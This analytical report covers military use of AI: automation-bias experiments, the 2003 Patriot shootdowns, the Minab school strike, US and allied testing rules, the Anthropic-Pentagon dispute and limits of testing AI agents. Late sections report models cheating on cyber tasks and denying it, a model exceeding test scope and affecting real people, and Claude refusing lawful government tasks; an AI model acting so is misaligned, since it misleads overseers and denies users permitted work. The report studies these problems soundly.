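Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested these tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser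 was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in training, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with some, and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge produces too much confidence. They think complete beginners trust AI too little and people who have learned a bit about it trust it too much.

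That reading goes somewhat beyond the data. The curve shows how often people followed advice, whether or not the advice was good. Many participants were also poor at the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5, and a person who can barely tell the planes apart may be wise to take advice. There is also little data at the experienced end of the curve, since only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. A more useful result for anyone who trains operators is that, among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.

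In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI.

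Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the study cannot show this. Cadets differ from other students in many ways besides their training, and the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The same study offers evidence that people trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would make distrust far more common than over-reliance. This probably overstates distrust, because the percentages seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected its advice. Each cadet faced five easier trials, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI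 advice. The published percentages are based on 516 trials, close to that total.

A real case of people trusting a system too little is better evidence. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

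Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as still in training (4.6 per cent), while the civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and it would be an advantage in an army with honest and competent testers. In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers had set the correctness of the advice at random. Any mistake the testers make will also mislead officers who take such labels seriously.

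These findings concern only errors in which people act on bad advice. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Omissions may matter more for agents that search and filter, as in the missile-launcher example.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Hornet as a ballistic missile.

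The crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol on a screen that meant a missile was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. Part of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

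The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered types of missile from all over the world. It also found that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on those specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. They add that the crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings.

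The crew that fired on the Tornado clearly had the authority to intervene, but nothing else a supervisor needs. They did not know how loosely the system defined a missile, and they lacked the wider air picture and could not obtain it in a minute. It seems harsh to call this automation bias, because most of the evidence that should have raised doubt was held elsewhere, and waiting for it would have put their lives at risk if the system was right.

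### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media count 168 children and 14 adults. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System.

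Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans of attack, according to the Pentagon's digital chief, Cameron Stanley, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Kahn and colleagues note that before the war, twenty people at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude alongside Maven for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". None of these accounts shows that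 Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target.

The age of the intelligence is much better documented. Satellite images show that the school got its own entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target and passed it to Central Command, according to a New York Times report cited in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. An analyst had flagged the site in 2019, but nobody preparing the strike saw the note because the computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder.

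The system that people did use also contained warnings. Zachary Cohen of CNN writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed alerts in targeting databases warning that information on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts prompted users to re-verify the old intelligence.

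People disagree about how much AI was to blame for the school strike in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials who said in March that the base would have been on a list that analysts had compiled over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. Human reviewers look at such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search would have turned up the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) that month also thought a common human error was more likely than a fault in new technology.

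Later reporting gives AI a larger role in the strike. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who blamed old intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds that the cuts affected staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and that the AI was Palantir's system. The September account deserves more weight than those from March because investigators had by then interviewed the people involved, but it still depends on unnamed officials describing a document the public cannot read.

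The two accounts are compatible. Analysts may have put the school on the list years before Maven existed, and commanders may then have relied on Maven to process the list so quickly that nobody reopened the old entries. The most important open question is whether the alerts about stale data appeared on the screen where officers approved the strike. If they did, the officers disregarded a correct warning, which is the opposite of automation bias. If Maven showed the target without the alert, the officers had little reason to doubt the target.

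Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). A company cannot learn from a customer's mistakes with its model unless it can see how the customer used it.

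The Pentagon has said very little about the strike. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. An investigator from outside Central Command gave the command findings in April, and in May its commander said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July an official told CNN that the inquiry was delayed because it had to examine failures going back years. President Trump conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible" but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Hegseth's advisers then told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School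 Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

### How pace multiplies missed errors

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target.

Suppose a team reviews 60 recommendations an hour, or one a minute. Two per cent are wrong, or 1.2 an hour, and the team catches 70 per cent of those. It misses the other 0.36 an hour, or about three in an eight-hour shift. The headquarters then speeds up to 180 recommendations an hour with the same team and software, which leaves 20 seconds for each. There are now 3.6 wrong recommendations an hour. If the team catches only 30 per cent of them, it misses 2.52 an hour, or about 20 in a shift.

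| | Slower pace | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations per hour | 60 | 180 |
| Time for each | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations per hour (2%) | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 30% |
| Errors that pass per hour | 0.36 | 2.52 |

The pace tripled, but missed errors rose sevenfold because reviewers were also more likely to miss each one. The developer would have to cut the error rate from 2 per cent to about 0.29 per cent to return to 0.36 missed errors an hour through better software alone. Adding two more teams would restore the minute per recommendation. If the teams again caught 70 per cent of errors, they would miss 1.08 an hour, which is three times the original number and proportional to the increase in output.

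The drop from 70 to 30 per cent is an assumption, and a real team might see a smaller one. Not every missed error kills someone, since later checks may stop it. The strike rate in Iran, a thousand targets in 24 hours or about 42 an hour, still gives some sense of scale. But many teams shared that work, and analysts had prepared many of the targets long before, so the rate does not measure how long anyone spent on one target.

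### What armed forces can measure

The simplest measure is the rejection rate, the share of recommendations that people turn down. Richard and colleagues recommend recording every rejection with its reason, because when people approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. The rate is easy to misread on its own. If the team in the illustration rejects only wrong recommendations, its rejection rate falls from 1.4 per cent to 0.6 per cent. A commander could take this as a sign that the software had improved, because the rate would also be 0.6 per cent if the error rate had fallen to about 0.86 per cent and the team still caught 70 per cent of errors.

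Time per decision helps tell these cases apart. If opening and reading the source images takes at least 40 seconds and the typical approval takes 15, reviewers are not reading them. Logs could also record which evidence they opened. But a reviewer can keep a file open for a minute while thinking about something else, so time shows only whether a proper check was possible.

Planting errors is a direct way to measure how often people catch them. Airport security services already do this by inserting stored images of weapons into scans of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A headquarters could do the same in exercises by mixing known mistakes into an agent's recommendations, such as a target whose supporting image is ten years old. If staff caught 35 out of 50, the estimated detection rate would be 70 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 56 to 81 per cent. That is precise enough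 to distinguish a team that catches most errors from one that catches a third. Running the test at 60 and then at 180 recommendations an hour would replace the guess used in the illustration with a measurement.

The exercise should include correct recommendations that look suspicious, because otherwise staff could score perfectly by rejecting everything. It should also include targets that the agent has wrongly left out, to test whether staff notice omissions, which the West Point experiment could not do. People who expect a test will look harder than usual, so the results probably show their best performance.

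After a real strike, the equivalent check is to go back and see what the weapon hit. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made the decision. The US military has a three-stage damage assessment for this. In the Minab case, it finished the first two stages within a week. Cohen's sources said that the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

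## What assurance is and what military rules now require

Planting errors can show how often a staff catches bad recommendations, but a commander would need to know much more before relying on a system. An assurance case brings together claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the two.

### A small assurance case

Some fighter aircraft have software that can save a pilot who has blacked out. It compares the aircraft's path with a stored terrain map and, if a crash is seconds away, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Suppose an air force claims that, on a squadron's training flights, this software will fail in fewer than one in 100 dangerous dives.

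For evidence, testers fly or simulate 300 such dives, and the function saves the aircraft every time. They can then be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 100 dives on average, though not that it never fails. If it failed once in 100 dives, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the test dives resemble the dives the squadron will make, and the air force has to justify that assumption separately. It would need to show that the tests covered the same speeds, angles, loads and terrain in about the same proportions, using maps no better than the squadron's. Suppose one dangerous dive in five happens over mountains where the map is out of date, and the testers never flew there. If the function fails in one in ten of those dives, it fails in two of every 100 dangerous dives, twice the claimed limit,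 even though it passed all 300 tests.

Writing the argument down makes a gap like this easier to find, because a reviewer can ask where the maps came from. But it helps only if someone is looking for faults. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety alone. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because people assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe.

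### Testing, evaluation, legal review and fielding

The work done before a weapon enters service, often all called "testing", includes several different jobs. Suppose testers launch the radar-hunting drone 50 times at a range, and it dives on the right radar 46 times. Recording that result is testing. Evaluation means working out what the result implies. If all four misses came in the ten runs when a civilian weather radar was also transmitting, the drone failed in 40 per cent of those runs, and its overall success rate of 92 per cent would be a poor guide to an attack near an airport.

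Lawyers ask whether the law of war permits a weapon and its intended use. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to conduct this review for new weapons. The United States did not join, but its own rules require a similar review. A weapon that works every time can still be illegal, such as a laser built to blind soldiers permanently.

An official then decides whether to field the weapon, based on how much confidence the assurance evidence justifies and how much the weapon is needed. The official may accept a poorly tested drone because an attack is expected tomorrow, or turn down a well-tested one because nobody needs it.

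### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual targets or the specific group of targets. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a missile sent to attack any tank in a valley is autonomous.

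Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how its crew uses it. A homing missile that finds its target after launch is still semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. The definition in the UN experts' report depends instead on what a system is capable of doing.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the decision on development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the decision on fielding. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings take it outside what the officials approved.

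The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

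The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, since there is no time for officials to meet about each incoming missile. But it covers air-defence batteries like the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still be tested.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements, but the board that Hegseth created in January to waive non-statutory requirements could presumably set them aside too, because the directive is internal policy. The directive also does not ban anything outright, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023).

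Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for input. If developers later change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The Department of Defense did not set a number for "sufficient confidence", and the standard depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake could be. This flexibility makes sense because a jammer and a missile should not have to meet the same figure, but it also lets officials in a hurry accept weak evidence.

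The directive's stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The aim is to reduce these engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, because a weapon could avoid them entirely by never firing.

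The definition works well for a missile that veers off towards the wrong ship, but it is harder to apply to the strike on the school in Minab. The planners apparently meant to hit the building but thought it was a military site, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as unintended. Either way, test firing would not have uncovered an out-of-date entry in a target list.

The directive may soon change. In a June memorandum, President Trump ordered an update by 3 September, but the January 2023 text is still the latest known version. The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Congress could also pass a statute, which would be harder to waive than a directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved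 such rules, though the committee's vote does not change the law.

### An agent that recommends targets but does not fire

The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, and other systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an agent that sends unarmed boats on patrol or the Army's agents for defending networks.

Whether the directive's testing rules apply to an agent that recommends targets depends largely on where the software is installed. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to find possible targets, point them out to operators and prioritize selected targets. Suppose a company writes a program that ranks possible missile launchers. If the Army builds it into the fire-control console of a rocket battery, it is part of a weapon and the testing rules apply. If a headquarters runs the same program on a staff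 officer's laptop and sends the results to the battery by message, the directive probably does not apply, even though the same ranking error could kill the same people.

If every computer that contributes to a strike counted as part of a weapon system, the exclusion for non-weapons would exclude very little. Some lawyers might still argue that the laptop counts, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons together with the related equipment, people and services they need to function.

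CSIS would remove this problem by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system and updating the definition to match. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, because people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare", which could be dangerous. CSIS's proposal handles the laptop example better, since tighter definitions of weapons would still leave out software that is not a weapon. But it would also apply rules written for missiles to a large amount of office software, including maps and message systems. A rule covering any software that proposes or ranks targets would be narrower and easier to apply.

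A targeting agent that falls outside the directive is still subject to the law of war and to the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. The principles call for testing within "explicit, well-defined uses". That standard would be hard to meet, if it were enforced, for an agent whose main attraction is that it can take on tasks nobody defined in advance.

### Guidance below the directive

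The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the most detailed American advice. It is for government teams that test systems during development, and covers machines that act in the physical world. These teams often receive requirements that are too vague to test. They may also have to test "black box" software, whose behaviour in untried situations they cannot predict. When no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester.

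The guidebook recommends assurance cases and runtime assurance, among other methods. In runtime assurance, a separate monitor watches a complex system while it works and intervenes when the system leaves safe limits. For the boat in the strait, a small program with its own satellite receiver could cut the engine one mile before the territorial boundary, whatever the agent had ordered. Testers can check a program like that much more thoroughly than they can check the agent.

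The Department of Defense describes the guidebook as "not a directive", so nobody has to follow it. It also leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, so a targeting agent on a laptop can fall outside both the binding rule and the most detailed advice.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published broader frameworks in 2024. They deal separately with testing an AI model, its integration into a larger system, the people who work with it, and its use in operational conditions. A team applying them to the missile-launcher agent might first test the model on images whose contents are known. It could then check that the agent reads the newest register of buildings, see whether staff notice a badly ranked site, and finally run the whole headquarters through an exercise. These tests would cover most of what went wrong in that example, but the frameworks, too, are only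 advice.

Britain has gone further in making its rules on AI compulsory. The Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. Part 1 is a directive that the ministry's organisations must follow, and it covers AI in general, including decision support. Teams must assess the ethical risks of their projects, and each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for those risks. British project teams also have long experience of writing safety cases for equipment, which should help them with AI agents as long as they avoid the mistakes made in the Nimrod safety case.

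NATO's members agreed principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. These include reliability and "governability", which means being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The alliance later set up a board to turn the principles into a certification standard, and in its 2024 strategy it called for a shared approach to testing. Its technical standards bind only the members that adopt them. NATO bought a version of Maven for its own command in 2025, about six months after setting out the requirement. Officers from 32 countries could therefore rely on one system while their governments apply different tests to their own software.

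| | Who has to follow it | Whether it covers an agent that only recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | US defence organisations | Only as part of a weapon system |
| US 2025 guidebook | Nobody | No |
| US 2024 frameworks | Nobody | Yes |
| UK JSP 936, Part 1 | UK Ministry of Defence | Yes |
| NATO principles | Members, as a political commitment | Yes |

### Who does the checking

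Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons, approves test plans for major programmes, and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated other work and the change would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The office's legal powers did not change, so a major weapon programme still cannot move to full production until the office has reported on its operational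 tests. But half the staff cannot examine the same number of programmes as closely, particularly when many of the new ones contain AI that needs retesting after each update.

The legal power to delay production is also a poor fit for agents, because there is no production to delay when a headquarters rents software. Unless the office adds such a system to its list, the developer and the unit acquiring it do most of the checking.

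The public has one fairly clear account of how this works for language models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), outside cloud companies and the department itself test each new version of Anthropic's model Claude before anyone approves it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests. These tests are an independent check on the model, but an agent built on it needs its own tests. The department now also wants to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to test either the model or the agent.

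### Who may set the limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

An assurance case covers a particular use, so someone has to decide which uses are acceptable. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after disagreeing over whether a supplier may help make that decision.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the defence department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

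Anthropic based its case partly on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models fail. In assurance terms, he was saying that the evidence did not support the claim for that use. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Better test results could answer the argument about reliability, but not this one. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

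The government argues that people who answer to voters should decide how the country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic's terms would have ruled out a use that department officials could approve. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

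Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait to reach a company by phone.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop doing any business with it. Michael then set out the reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

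The two courts that have ruled so far disagree. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply-chain risks. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law, the Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

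Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case.

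The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of a battle looks weak. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The model does not change after delivery, so the "drift" that Michael warned about would have to come from a replacement model, which the department tests before use. Because Anthropic lacked access to the deployed model and its users' questions, its limits were only promises in a contract, and it could not check whether anyone kept them.

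The government has a stronger case about refusals. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one case in Lin's order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, an agent that refuses an officer's lawful task at a bad moment is unreliable, whatever the reason. Any supplier could also train a future model to refuse in rare situations that the department's tests might miss, and the courts disagreed about whether distrust of Anthropic was enough to single it out.

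Neither court gave suppliers a right to control how the military uses their products. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose another company, and the appeals judges left it to the president and the secretary to weigh the risks. In practice, a supplier's limit lasts only as long as the government wants the product enough to accept the limit. But changing suppliers does not address Amodei's argument about reliability. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the department would need evidence that a replacement can do the jobs Anthropic said Claude could not.

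## Why test results for AI agents may not hold in the field

Evidence that a model can do a military job comes mainly from tests, and a test result is useful to a commander only if the system in the field behaves like the one tested. Engineers have decades of practice judging this for torpedoes and radars, but very little for AI agents. The August 2026 study of command and control by Richard and colleagues covers the problem in the most detail. They say the weakness is in the argument that links evidence to claims. A test team can make a sensible claim and run honest tests, yet still lack a good reason to believe that the results will carry over to the field.

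### The evidence behind the study

The researchers screened 26 documents on testing and certifying AI-enabled or autonomous systems, and extracted 240 practices, such as test methods, metrics and required procedures. They then identified the assumptions these practices make about the system under test, keeping only those that a practice's description stated or directly implied. They compared these assumptions with the properties of AI agents and worked through what could go wrong in five imagined command settings. They also interviewed a dozen people who work on operational testing, defence procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

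The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts and used public documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO. A classified programme may already have solved some of the problems they describe, and the study contains little about how China or Russia tests anything. More importantly, the researchers ran no experiments. They inferred from the way agents work that established methods would not work well, and they drew much of their technical evidence from civilian agents. There is little military experience to check this against because many uses of agents are still experimental, as Rickli and Knappe noted in April. The study is a good guide to how a test programme could mislead a commander, but it cannot show how often that happens.

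### Seven properties that make agents hard to test

Richard and colleagues name seven properties of agents. The naval agent that looked for a ship to replace a broken-down frigate could show all of them.

| Property | What it means | How the naval agent might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | It keeps information between sessions and operators | It applies last week's fuel limit to a new task |
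| Flexible objectives | It changes its priorities without an instruction | It starts to favour saving fuel over arriving on time |
| Expanding integration | It connects to more tools and databases after approval | It gains access to an ally's ship positions |
| Open-ended actions | It puts together actions that nobody listed in advance | It proposes refuelling a destroyer on the way |
| Active search for information | It chooses its own sources | It consults a weather service |
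| Accumulated variation | Small early differences lead to different results | It finds a tanker in one run and misses it in the next |
| Delegation | It hands work to other agents, often in ordinary language | It asks another agent to find the tanker |

Human staff officers have most of these properties too. They remember things, reinterpret orders and ask colleagues for help. Armed forces rely on them, but with long experience of how officers who pass a staff course later perform in a headquarters. They have no comparable record for agents, whose abilities are also more uneven than people's.

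The seven properties weaken eight assumptions of ordinary testing. Three of the assumptions are about whether testers can specify the system in advance, and three are about whether it stays stable. The other two are that testers can predict the whole system's behaviour from tests of its parts, and that a person can supervise it.

### Specifying what an agent may do

Testers cannot test every situation, so they sort situations into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test a few from each. To do this, they must know roughly what the system can do, what inputs it will receive and which other systems it will connect to.

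Suppose an agent tracks army units and recommends where to move them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Testers who sort by type of action would put both proposals in the same class, because each reassigns one unit. If they tried only the first, they would not learn that the agent can leave the main force exposed just before an attack. They could add a separate class for screening units, but other dangerous combinations might involve a bridge or a fuel convoy, and testers cannot list them all.

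Testers have difficulty specifying an AI agent's inputs because the agent chooses many of them. If they simulate fog when testing a ship-tracking agent, for example, the agent may respond by querying different sensors. If its accuracy then drops, the testers cannot easily tell whether the fog or the change of sensors caused it.

Testers can also be wrong about what a system connects to. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The company that built the tests made this mistake about its own test environment. Such environments are usually much easier to control than a military network that allies join.

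Even when testers know what an agent can do, they have to decide what counts as success. An agent may reach a correct answer by a bad method. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five models cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In a headquarters, an agent could report a strait clear of mines by copying yesterday's report. It would be right on most days, so a tester who marks only final answers would give it a high score.

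### Staying the same after the test

Testers normally assume that repeating a trial gives another independent sample of the same behaviour. With an agent, each step shapes the next, so a small difference early in a run can change the rest of the run. Two staffs that give the same planning agent the same problem may receive different plans, even if neither has made a mistake.

The UK's AISI asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A test of only five runs could easily have missed the problem, because five runs picked at random from the 43 would include none of those nine about 29 per cent of the time.

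An agent with memory can also change without any new software, yet testers assume that their results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system. Suppose an agent tracks the ships around a naval task group. During the midnight watch, a fishing boat's track disappears near a headland, and the agent infers that the boat has entered harbour. The officer who takes over at four o'clock sees the boat listed as "in harbour", next to ships that radar has confirmed. The agent treats its guess as a fact too, and stops looking for the boat. Because the software version is the same, the configuration records show no change and nobody orders a new test.

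The navy could clear the agent's memory at each change of watch, which would make it more like the system that testers examined. But each new officer would start without the history that the agent was supposed to preserve. A better solution in this example is to label every entry as observed or inferred. That would take little effort, but it would work only if the agent applied the labels correctly and kept them when it summarised its notes.

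The remaining assumption about stability is that the agent's goal stays fixed. An agent that coordinates several levels of command may move air defence from a port to an airfield because new intelligence pointed to the airfield, or because it misread the commander's intent. Only the misreading is goal drift, but an observer would see the same move in either case. Richard and colleagues found no accepted test that distinguishes the two.

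### Combining agents that passed separately

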